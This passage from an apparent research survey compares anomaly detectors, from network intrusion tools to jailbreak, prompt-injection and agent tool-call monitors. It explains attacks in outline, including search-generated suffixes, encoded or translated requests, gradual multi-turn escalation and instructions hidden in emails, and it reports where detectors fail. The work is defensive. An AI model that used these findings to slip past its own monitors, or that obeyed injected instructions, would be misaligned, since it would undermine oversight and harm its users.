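distance = the sum over all bytes of |frequency − mean| / (standard deviation + α).

This is a simplified form of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of normal variation. The full version also accounts for bytes that tend to occur together and uses squares, which take longer to compute. The small constant α prevents division by zero when a byte never appeared in training.

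Suppose there were only three byte values, with mean frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. A packet with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would be 2 + 0 + 5 = 7 units from the mean, if α is small enough to ignore. Wang and Stolfo suggest a threshold of 256 for real packets, which allows each frequency to vary by one standard deviation on average. The equivalent for three byte values is 3, so this packet would trigger an alarm.

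In tests on simulated traffic from 1999, the best version of PAYL caught 57 of 97 attacks with a false positive rate (FPR) below 1 percent on each service. On web traffic alone, it caught nearly all the attacks at an FPR of about 0.1 percent. It did worse on e-mail and remote log-ins, where people type free text. One of the harder attacks was a fake e-mail that sent the reader to a malicious site through a normal-looking address.

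Wang and Stolfo also tested PAYL on real traffic to Columbia University's computer science web server. After training on two days in August 2003, it flagged 1.3 percent of packets from a day in September. After training on the September traffic itself, it flagged 0.09 percent. Students had started to upload PDF files with their applications, and PDFs contain many bytes that are rare in ordinary web requests.

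### Artefacts in the DARPA data

The simulated traffic came from a 1999 evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency, after a similar one in 1998. Real traffic contains private information, so the laboratory imitated the traffic of an air force base and added attacks at known times. The 1999 data covered three weeks for training and two for testing, with 201 attacks of 58 types in the test weeks. Researchers could compare their detectors on the same attacks for the first time, and many kept using the data for years.

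McHugh (2000) objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its background traffic would cause false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks carry many malformed packets from faulty software and badly configured machines. If a simulation leaves them out, a detector that reacts to malformed packets will raise far fewer false alarms in the test than it would on a real network.

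*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with traffic from a university server. One difference was in the "time to live", a counter in each packet that goes down by one at every router. Most background packets had a value of 127 or 254, while the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks. A detector could use these values to find attacks without learning anything about how attacks work. Mahoney and Chan also wrote a detector that examined only one byte of the packets that open connections, and it was competitive with some of the best systems from the original evaluation.

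The simulated traffic was also too regular. It came from relatively few addresses and programs, whereas new ones kept appearing on the real server. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, all five anomaly detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the remaining detections made more sense.

PAYL reads only the contents of packets, so the time-to-live values can't explain its results. But if the simulated web requests were too uniform, its false positive rate could have been lower than it would be on a real server. Wang and Stolfo acknowledged that the simulation had problems but considered it useful for comparing methods. It is less useful for predicting how many alarms an operator will get.

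### Sequences longer than the window

Even with realistic data, a good score may depend on which attacks the test includes. Hofmeyr and colleagues found that stide needed a window of at least six calls to detect every intrusion in their data, and other researchers adopted six without knowing why it worked. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion looked for the reason.

They defined a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in the training data, although every shorter piece of it does. In the earlier example, read-read-read is a minimal foreign sequence of length three. With a window of two calls, stide would check only read-read, which occurs in the training data, and raise no alarm.

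Tan and Maxion created a million-item stream of artificial training data and inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine items into test streams. They ran stide with every window length from two to fifteen, and it detected a sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. A detector that estimated the probability of each item from the items before it detected every sequence at every window length, because the pieces of the inserted sequences were rare in the training data. Stide only checks whether a window appears in the training data, not how often.

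They also repeated the original experiment. One attack, which abused an old e-mail feature for decoding files, went undetected until the window reached six calls, so its shortest unfamiliar sequence must have been six calls long. The window size needed depends on the attack, and a different one could require seven calls or twenty.

Very long windows cause too many false alarms to be practical. On Inoue and Somayaji's name server, whole windows of 10 calls produced about 34 false alarms a day, and windows of 32 produced more than 1,500. An operator also has to choose a length before knowing what the next attack will look like. If an attack uses only familiar windows, adjusting the alarm threshold won't reveal it, and attackers later learned to construct such attacks on purpose.

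### Sommer and Paxson's explanation

By 2010, machine learning was filtering spam and recommending products, but operators of network intrusion detectors still relied almost entirely on signatures. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that anomaly detection in networks is unusually hard for machine learning.

Sommer and Paxson's central point is that machine learning is better at recognizing what resembles its examples than what doesn't. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, so it only has to tell them apart. An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples and treats anything unlike them as a possible attack. This assumes a closed world, in which the examples cover nearly everything harmless. PAYL's August traffic didn't cover the September PDFs. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known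 attacks, although anomaly detection was attractive because it promised to find new ones.

Mistakes also have unusually serious consequences in intrusion detection. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, and a spam filter can let some spam through as long as it rarely blocks real mail. But a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage, so the designer can't easily accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

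Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between finding something unusual and giving an operator a report to act on. Most of PAYL's remaining alarms on the Columbia traffic were for requests that were in fact strange. In some of them, the standard label "Referer" had become "Weferer", apparently because of a privacy product, which was abnormal but not an attack. What counts as an attack also depends on local rules, since a university may allow file sharing that a bank forbids. Kruegel and Vigna ran into the same problem. *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks*, which they wrote with Robertson and another colleague, says that anomaly detectors were known for producing many false positives and giving little or no information about the type of attack.

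Normal network traffic also varies more than people expect. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can all change sharply within hours or even seconds for harmless reasons. Comparing Monday morning with other Monday mornings gives a steadier picture, as does averaging over longer periods, though averaging can hide a short attack.

Anomaly-based detectors are hard to evaluate. Organizations rarely share real traffic because it is private, and removing the private information may also remove what a detector needs. Simulated traffic has artefacts like those in the DARPA data. Researchers may need to know a great deal about a network to tell whether an odd connection was an attack, whereas they can usually recognize spam by reading it. Attackers also have a reason to mislead the detector.

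Sommer and Paxson recommended starting from a particular threat and environment, and then asking whether machine learning is the right tool. The designer should be able to explain why a feature would separate attacks from normal activity. Kruegel and Vigna could explain their features, since an attack that overflows a program's memory has to send a lot of text, and one that reaches files outside the permitted folder needs many dots and slashes. It is harder to explain why attacks in general should have unusual byte frequencies. Sommer and Paxson also suggested grouping alarms, giving analysts more context, and studying why a detector succeeds, which sometimes reveals a simple feature that works without machine learning.

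They argue from examples and experience, and don't measure how much each difficulty contributed to the lack of use. Some of the difficulties seem smaller for language models. An analyst can often read a flagged prompt and tell what the user requested, and researchers can publish collections of jailbreaks without exposing anyone's network. The closed-world problem may be worse, because a general-purpose chatbot has to accept questions on any subject in any style.

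### Attacks that are common or look normal

Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, questioned assumptions that researchers had carried over from Denning's model. Denning modeled users on a single computer, where an intrusion might well be rare and unlike the user's normal behavior. Later researchers applied the same reasoning to networks, where automated programs probe almost every machine constantly.

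The traffic used to test web detectors sometimes contained real attacks. Kruegel and Vigna's logs contained many requests from the Code Red and Nimda worms, which the detector ignored because they were aimed at software that the servers didn't run. Wang and Stolfo found Code Red II, which they had not inserted, in their Columbia traffic. If such attacks are common during training, a detector may learn that they are normal. Wang and Stolfo proposed removing outliers from the training data for their detector, PAYL, and then retraining it, but this works only if attacks are a small minority and look different from the rest.

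When attacks are frequent, a larger share of alarms are real, but an operator gains little from thousands of correct alarms about a worm that targets software the server doesn't run.

Gates and Taylor also doubted that most unusual activity is malicious, or that most attacks look unusual. They questioned whether researchers could obtain training data free of attacks, whether a false positive rate above 1 percent was acceptable, and whether administrators could interpret the alarms. A detector can fail on any of these points even if its model of normal behaviour is accurate.

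### Errors that persisted

Similar problems continued after researchers moved on from the DARPA data. Arp, Quiring, Pendlebury and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the previous decade of leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, in which the data don't represent the conditions where the detector will run. Another was data snooping, in which a detector is trained on information it wouldn't have in practice, such as examples from the future.

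One experiment compared Kitsune, a detector that uses a group of neural networks to learn normal traffic, with a much simpler method that counted packets in ten-second periods and flagged unusual counts. The simpler method did better on data from an attack by Mirai, a program that takes over cameras and other small devices. The original result had shown that Kitsune could detect the attack, but not that the task required neural networks.

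Their list of errors also includes spurious correlations, like the time-to-live values in the DARPA data, and neglect of the base rate. Some research on AI agents repeats these errors, including the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues criticized for their high shares of attacks.

### Unseen attacks that the detectors caught

Despite these failures, all three detectors caught attacks without needing a description of them. The system-call method detected four working exploits after training only on normal runs, and Kruegel and Vigna's detector caught eleven exploits against programs in regular use at TU Vienna. PAYL found a worm and a buffer overflow in unlabelled real traffic. Wang, Cretu and Stolfo later reported in *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation* that PAYL could detect new worms accurately when it trained on the traffic of the site it protected. They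 compared alarms on incoming and outgoing traffic to spot a worm as it began to spread, and used the results to generate signatures automatically.

The attacks were new to the detectors, but the designers had some prior knowledge of such attacks. Mutz and colleagues wrote that they chose their features after studying how a large set of known attacks appeared in system calls. They acknowledged that future kinds of attack might look normal by those features. Such a detector has a good chance of catching a new exploit that resembles old ones in length, characters or structure, but a poor chance of catching one that works differently.

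The settings were also narrow. The detectors did best when they watched one program, one parameter or one service, and when software rather than a person produced most of the input. Sendmail's code restricts the order of its system calls, and a web form restricts what a browser sends. Anomaly detection later found lasting use in some equally restricted settings. An AI agent that performs one routine task with a few tools may be restricted enough for the same approach, but a chatbot that answers the public is closer to Google's search box, which accepts whatever people type.

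## Experiments on jailbreaks and injected text

Most tests of jailbreak and injection detectors use a fixed set of published attacks and a set of harmless prompts. Nobody rewrites the attacks to evade the detector, and no prompt follows an earlier conversation. These conditions are easy, similar to those in which stide and PAYL first did well. Even so, shape features find only a few kinds of attack, and detectors that use the model's internal state miss most attacks when the false positive rate must stay near 1 percent.

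### Perplexity filters

Researchers began using perplexity to filter jailbreaks in 2023, soon after the release of the suffix-search algorithm GCG. The perplexity of N tokens is the Nth root of the reciprocal of the product of their probabilities. If the four tokens of a prompt have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/100, the product is 1/10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10.

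*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small language model that was already old, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG attacks, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Every GCG attack scored above 200, apart from some strings that the algorithm had not yet altered. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were single words or short phrases, or contained mathematics, program code, misspellings or foreign words.

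GCG attacks are fairly long because they add a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, which removed most of the false alarms. On the test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was as low as that of ordinary text.

A long prompt can also hide a short suffix from a perplexity filter. Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, and a ten-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 69. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a windowed filter that splits the prompt into ten-token pieces and flags it if any piece exceeds the threshold. The threshold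 was the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so no request from that collection could trigger the filter without a suffix.

The plain and windowed perplexity filters both caught nearly every GCG attack on five small open models. The plain filter also flagged 6 percent of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9 percent, and as many as 16 percent on one model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one ordinary request in ten. They suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of refusing them.

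Perplexity has the same limitation when used to detect injections. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter on retrieved e-mails worked extremely well against an attack that produces meaningless strings but poorly against one that produces readable text.

### Characters per token

Some jailbreaks encode a request so that the model can read it but a safety filter can't. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects such text with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. A tokenizer has single tokens for frequent strings, including most common English words. Encoded text contains few of these strings, so the tokenizer breaks it into shorter pieces.

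Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token, so the detector would flag only the enciphered version.

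For the main test, Zychlinski and Kainan took almost 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each in five ways: the Caesar cipher, Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits), binary, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. With each of four tokenizers, the method classified between 99.1 and 99.9 percent of the texts correctly. It worked on passages of only about three tokens, so a sliding window could find an encoded passage within ordinary text. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals.

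For each tokenizer, the detector's accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings. This suggests that nearly all the errors were false alarms on ordinary prompts. If so, the false positive rate was between about 0.4 and 1.2 percent, which is low for a test that takes so little compute. But the experiment only measured whether the detector recognizes encoded text, and most of the prompts were harmless, whether encoded or not. A programmer who pastes in a Base64 string and asks what it contains would trigger the same alarm as an attacker.

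Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan handle this by adding GPT-2's tokenizer. It splits a single Chinese character into several pieces, which reveals that the text is in another script. They didn't test encoded attacks in those scripts.

### Word counts

Word counts fall between shape and content, because the program doesn't interpret the words but their presence carries some of the meaning. In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts for each of four collections of attacks. The collections held plain harmful requests, GCG attacks, jailbreaks from sites such as Reddit and Discord, and attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot in an online game. MoJE raises an alarm if any of the four classifiers puts the probability of an attack at 50% or more. Because it learns from known attacks,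 it is closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection.

The data contained 2,690 attacks and about 59,000 harmless prompts, and a fifth of the data served as the test set. MoJE caught 90 percent of the attacks with a precision of 97 percent, which implies an FPR of about 0.15 percent. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to judge whether a conversation is safe, caught 36 percent of the same attacks.

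MoJE caught 7 percent of the harmful prompts in one collection it hadn't been trained on and none in two others. After Cornacchia and colleagues trained an additional classifier for each collection, it caught 94 percent in the first, 60 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third. The third collection, XSTest, also contains harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and MoJE's false positive rate on these rose from zero to 8.6 percent. Llama Guard had the same false positive rate on XSTest but caught 78 percent of the harmful prompts, and it caught about 85 percent in each of the other two collections. Llama Guard's training data may have included similar prompts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to MoJE.

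A version of MoJE that counted single characters instead of words still caught 62 percent of the attacks, with a precision of 88 percent. GCG suffixes contain a lot of punctuation, which partly explains this result. But the harmful and harmless prompts also came from different sources, and a classifier may have learned to recognize a source by its formatting. The time-to-live values in the DARPA data revealed attacks in a similar way.

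### Detectors that use the model's internal state

A language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, one set for each layer, and these may reflect what the prompt asks for even if its wording is unusual. Tehabsim and colleagues compared windowed perplexity with four detectors that use these numbers. They tested all five on four older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. The families included GCG-style suffixes, requests translated into Zulu, requests split into parts, and prompts that another language model had refined or made more persuasive.

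The simplest internal detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations and is trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. GradSafe calculates how the model's weights would change if the model were trained on the prompt, and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse.

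MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues studied most closely, ranks 1,600 harmless and harmful reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. For example, if the three nearest harmless references rank first, third and sixth, the average is 3.3. If no harmful references were mixed in among them, it would be 2. MTK repeats this at several layers and flags the prompt if the resulting series of average ranks is unlike those of harmless prompts. It is therefore an anomaly detector, even though it uses examples of harmful prompts.

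Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold on prompts from real chatbot users, aiming for an FPR of 1 percent. The table gives the average TPR over the twelve families, with each family counting equally, and the range of average AUROC across the four models.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% | 0.91–0.96 |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% | 0.79–0.95 |
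| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% | 0.59–0.93 |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% | 0.88–0.95 |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 0.52–0.60 |

The linear probe did best, catching 41.6 percent of attacks on Llama-3. If one prompt in 100 were an attack and the FPR were exactly 1 percent, about 30 percent of its alarms would be real. MTK had the highest AUROC in the experiment, 0.962 on Llama-3, but caught only 17.4 percent of attacks there.

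Several things limit how far these figures apply. The models are small and old, and Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect for all four models and GradSafe for three. They also counted attack prompts rather than harmful answers. Of the 40 answers they checked that met the criteria of HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour, only three contained help that someone could act on. Some of the missed attacks would therefore have done little harm. On the other hand, all the attacks were public, and none targeted the detectors.

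### A high AUROC with few detections

A detector can rank attacks well and still miss most of them, as MTK did with the SAA family on Llama-2. An SAA prompt puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds a suffix. MTK's AUROC for this family was 0.942, meaning that an SAA prompt scored higher than a harmless prompt 94 percent of the time. But because the SAA prompts were very similar, their scores lay close together, just below those of the highest-scoring harmless prompts. MTK therefore caught 11 percent of them at an FPR of 5.4 percent and all of them at 7.6 percent.

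The AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless prompts. No operator would choose those thresholds, but they count as much toward the score as one with an FPR of 1 percent.

Perplexity had the opposite pattern. Its average AUROC was barely above chance because most of the families consist of fluent text. But at the 1 percent setting, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the models and a quarter of those on Vicuna. Its TPR on the other eleven families averaged 4 to 10 percent. The four internal detectors caught almost no SAA prompts at this setting, except that GradSafe caught 10 percent on Vicuna.

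Tehabsim and colleagues also put 850 harmful requests into the SAA template, with and without the suffix. At an FPR of about 5 percent on Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7 percent of the prompts with the suffix and 97 percent of those without it. On Llama-2 the figures were 11 and 94 percent. The suffix that makes an attack easier to detect with a perplexity filter can therefore make it harder to detect with MTK. This is a good reason to use both, although together they would raise more false alarms. The suffix didn't have this effect on the other two models. With or without it, MTK caught nearly all the prompts on Mistral and few on Vicuna.

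### Thresholds for real users' prompts

Part of a detector's apparent success can come from a threshold that flags too many harmless prompts in real traffic. MTK on Llama-2 was the detector whose FPR rose from an intended 5 percent to 23.6 percent. Tehabsim and colleagues had calibrated it on Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Across the four models, MTK flagged 12 to 27 percent of real users' harmless prompts, GradSafe 8 to 30 percent, the linear probe 12 to 20 percent and windowed perplexity 12 to 17 percent. On a second set of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5 percent in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

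For MTK and the linear probe, one cause of the gap was that the harmless reference prompts also included some from Dolly, which made other Dolly prompts look especially normal. The small size of the calibration set didn't explain the gap, since equally small samples of real prompts gave better thresholds. Obvious attacks among the real prompts didn't explain it either, since removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

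With the threshold set on real prompts instead, MTK's average TPR fell from 97 to 57 percent on Llama-2 and from 93 to 74 percent on Llama-3. Tightening the FPR from 5 to 1 percent lowered these rates to the 12.5 and 17.4 percent in the table. PAYL had a similar problem with the PDF files at Columbia University. A chatbot's operator can remedy this by calibrating the threshold on its own users' prompts, if privacy rules allow it.

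### References for one family of attack

The choice of reference prompts also matters. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5 percent. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other families, before | Other families, after |
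|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On three models, the new references greatly improved detection of SAA and somewhat reduced detection of the other eleven families. On Mistral, they reduced detection of both SAA and the other families. The control didn't improve detection of SAA on any model, so the gains came from the shape of the new references.

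In a signature system such as Snort, a new rule may add false alarms, but the old rules still match what they matched before. MTK uses one score and one threshold. Adding reference examples changes the scores of all prompts, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold, so a fix for one attack can make MTK miss others. An operator who adds examples for each new jailbreak would need to retest every attack family each time.

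Results also depend on chance. Redrawing the reference prompts at random, with the test prompts held fixed, moved MTK's true positive rate for SAA on Mistral anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The random seed in the published version of MTK gave the best average AUROC of about 50 seeds on three models, and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why MTK's developers made that choice, but a result from one seed is weak evidence.

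### A signal that reversed on harmless prompts

Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects are a harder test than ordinary requests. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads a prompt. They used entropy, which is high when many tokens seem about equally likely, and calculated it from the prediction implied by a middle layer instead of the model's final prediction.

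The best feature on two of the three models was the share of steps at which the entropy falls. For example, if the entropy goes from 6 to 5, 5.5, 4, 3 and 2, it falls at four of the five steps, so the feature is 0.8. The feature needs no training, only a check of whether a high or low share is typical of harmful prompts for a given model. The harmful prompts came from three standard collections, which contain mostly plain requests rather than disguised ones. When these were tested against two sets of harmless prompts, the average AUROC was 0.94 on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 and 0.76 on Gemma.

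Nikolenko and colleagues then switched to harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones in style and subject. One is a request for advice on disposing of hazardous medical waste, and another is for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. The average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, and to 0.44 on Gemma.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the harmless prompts tended to score higher than the harmful ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.09, for one harmful collection on Llama-3.1, where the harmless prompt outscored the harmful one in 91 percent of pairs. The feature still separated the two collections well, but in the wrong direction, so it must have been measuring some property other than harm.

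Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, and they present it as a diagnostic finding rather than a finished detector. They leave a comparison with prompt length and perplexity to future work, so a much simpler feature might explain part of the result. A detector can evidently use information from inside a model without responding to the meaning of a prompt.

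### Injected instructions in e-mail and code

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, developed an anomaly detector that learns only from harmless examples. Their method, LCF, measures how much the model's representation of a prompt changes from each layer to the next. It works in four steps:

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's numbers from those of the next layer.
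2. Compare every difference with its mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts, and combine the results into one score per layer.
3. Combine the layer scores with a Mahalanobis distance, which, unlike PAYL's simplified form, allows for layers that tend to vary together.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that about 10 percent of harmless prompts should exceed.

Min and colleagues tested injections with 100 e-mail tasks and 100 questions about code, each with and without an inserted instruction. In one task, the user asks the amount of a payment, and the e-mail contains an instruction to ignore the question and answer in cipher. On Llama-3, the insertion raised the score from 3.5 to 19.0, far above the threshold of 5.2. LCF caught every one of these injections, on both kinds of task and all four models tested.

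But its FPR was 13 to 19 percent. If one e-mail in 1,000 contained an injection, an FPR of 15 percent would mean about 150 false alarms for each injection. An LCF alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only five to eight. An alarm from the best fine-tuned classifier in *PIDS-Bench*, which was trained on labelled injections, multiplied them by about 75 on its own test set. The comparison is rough because the tests used different data, but it suggests that training on labelled attacks improves detection a great deal.

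LCF again caught every case of malicious program code in e-mails. When the malicious code was among questions about code, where more code looks normal, LCF caught 43 percent of cases on Llama-3, 88 percent on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, 91 percent on Gemma-2 and 100 percent on the larger Qwen2.5 model. An anomaly detector is weakest when the attack resembles the text around it, although a larger model may represent the difference better.

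Min and colleagues checked whether LCF was just reacting to longer prompts and found that longer insertions raised the score less. But the attacks followed fixed templates from a single benchmark. In the printed examples, a bracketed label such as "assistant instruction" comes before each injection. If the real prompts included that label, detection was easier than it would be against a careful attacker. The method also needs harmless examples from the same kind of work, because a threshold based on general instructions didn't work for e-mail or code.

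The same detector, calibrated on general instructions, also flagged jailbreaks, at an FPR of 13 to 22 percent. It caught 92 to 100 percent of prompts based on the DAN role-play template. Undisguised harmful requests were harder to detect, with a TPR from 27 percent on Llama-3 to 92 percent on the larger Qwen2.5 model. LLMScan, a detector that trains on labelled attacks, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these requests for every model. The models' internal states therefore contained the information needed to detect them, but distance from normal was a poor way to extract it from the smaller models. This supports Sommer and Paxson's argument that machine learning is better at recognizing what resembles its examples. However, LLMScan must run the model 65 to 113 times for each prompt.

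### Which attacks have an unusual shape

Three kinds of attack stand out by the form of their text in these experiments. Suffixes from a search algorithm have high perplexity, encoded requests have few characters per token, and copies of a known template share its words. Each feature results from the method of attack, and the detector's designer can explain why, as Sommer and Paxson recommended.

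Translation is an intermediate case. A request in Zulu is unusual among mostly English prompts, whether it is an attack or a harmless question from a Zulu speaker. Content features did not handle translation reliably either. Tehabsim and colleagues found that in 9 of 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family other than SAA had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20 percent at an intended FPR of 5 percent. Zulu was one of these families in eight of the nine combinations.

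Jailbreaks in fluent English share no consistent pattern. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed every human-written jailbreak in its test set, and perplexity did little better on most of the fluent families in the later experiment. Content features can detect some of these attacks. At an FPR of about 5 percent, MTK caught 73 to 91 percent of the prompts from PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly revises an attack on another. It caught only 24 to 41 percent of the requests that Llama-2 had reworded to be persuasive, though there were just 37 of these.

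A readable injection is also ordinary text. "Send the report to this address" is normal in a user's request but may be an attack in a web page that the user asked an assistant to summarize. The sentence is hostile because of its source and its conflict with the task, and a detector can't compute either from the sentence's length, characters or perplexity.

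## Experiments on conversations and agent actions

A request that looks ordinary by itself may be one step in an attack. Stide looked for attacks in the order of a program's system calls, and researchers have tried the same idea on the turns of a conversation and the tool calls of an agent. Some attacks can be detected from the sequence, but many change only the content of the steps.

### Conversations as paths

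*PsychoPass* studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden subject gradually, so that no single message has to look hostile. Someone who wanted the library's chatbot to reveal the murderer in a novel might first ask how detective novels work, then which characters in this one had a motive, and finally what happens in the last chapter. In the experiment, one language model attacked three others and a copy of itself in conversations of up to eight turns. A language model also judged the attacks, and counted about 70 percent of the 7,525 as successful.

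A classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones using features of each conversation's path through embedding space, such as the path's length, its directness and how often it looped back. The AUROC was 0.991, but almost all of this was due to the number of turns in each conversation. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always ran to the eighth turn. A live monitor can't use this difference, because the total number of turns isn't available until the conversation ends.

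When the classifier was given only the first six turns of each of the 2,926 conversations that were long enough, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The best version caught 68 percent of the successful attacks, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40 percent of the failed ones. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was 0.61. A version of Llama Guard, which judges content, reached an AUROC of 0.57 on six turns and was no better than chance on four, so the shape of the path seems to contain some early information.

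However, every conversation in the data was an attack. *PsychoPass* only separates successful attacks from failed ones, so its AUROC is not comparable with those of the jailbreak detectors. A student who moves from general questions about a novel to specific ones about its ending may follow a path similar to an attack's, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that would cause a false alarm.

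### What a tool call says

Tool calls are a closer parallel to system calls, because an agent usually chooses them from a fixed set. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested two ways of describing tool calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, with 34 tools for work such as managing calendars and files. The attacks changed the arguments the agent sent to a tool, the tool's response, or both.

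The first description used metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments. A hash converts text into a number, but similar texts get unrelated numbers, so the number carries no information about the text's meaning. The second description used embeddings of the arguments and responses.

| Features | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.64 |
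| Embeddings | Graph neural network | 0.92 |
| Embeddings | Decision trees | 0.975 |

The neural network received the calls as a graph, with links between successive calls and between calls that shared data. The decision trees received only the average and maximum of the embeddings over the session, which discards the order of the calls. Since the trees did better, the order seems to have contributed little.

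Suppose an agent should open `minutes.docx`, but an attacker gets it to open `salaries.docx` instead. The normal and attacked sessions each contain one call to the same file reader, and the two files may be about the same length. The attack changes the file name in the call but not the tool being called, so Stide would find nothing unusual, and neither would a flow monitor that ignored the contents of packets.

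Even with embeddings, the detectors often missed attacks that changed only the arguments. In one run, the neural network caught 87 percent of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, 82 percent of those that changed only responses, and 37 percent (21 of 57) of those that changed only arguments. Replacing one file name with another moves the embedding only slightly. Recognizing that the agent has opened the wrong file requires comparing the file with the user's request, which Zavrak's features didn't include.

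Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can hide the weakness of metadata. The metadata classifier's AUROC was 0.90 with a random split, 26 points higher than when the test set contained only new tasks. For embeddings, the difference was 10 points. Different tasks use different tools, so a metadata classifier can learn to recognize a task it has already seen instead of an attack.

The 0.975 may also be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones from a single model, so the embeddings may partly have captured that model's style. On ATBench, a dataset with 2,084 tools and shorter sessions, the classifier with the highest AUROC, 0.78, caught 61 percent of attacks at an FPR of 21 percent.

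All of these classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so they aren't strictly anomaly detectors. Zavrak also tried training a network on harmless sessions before giving it any labels. This gave no reliable advantage, even when labelled examples were scarce.

### Attacks that change the sequence

The names of the tools an agent calls can be more informative when an attack gives the agent extra work. Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift, a dataset of artificial sessions in which injections make an agent do things like send money or data. A classifier that only counted the calls to each tool had an AUROC of 0.79 on new tasks. A neural network that read the calls in order, along with features such as response length, reached 0.94 on familiar tasks. It caught 68 percent of the attacks at an FPR of 4.5 percent.

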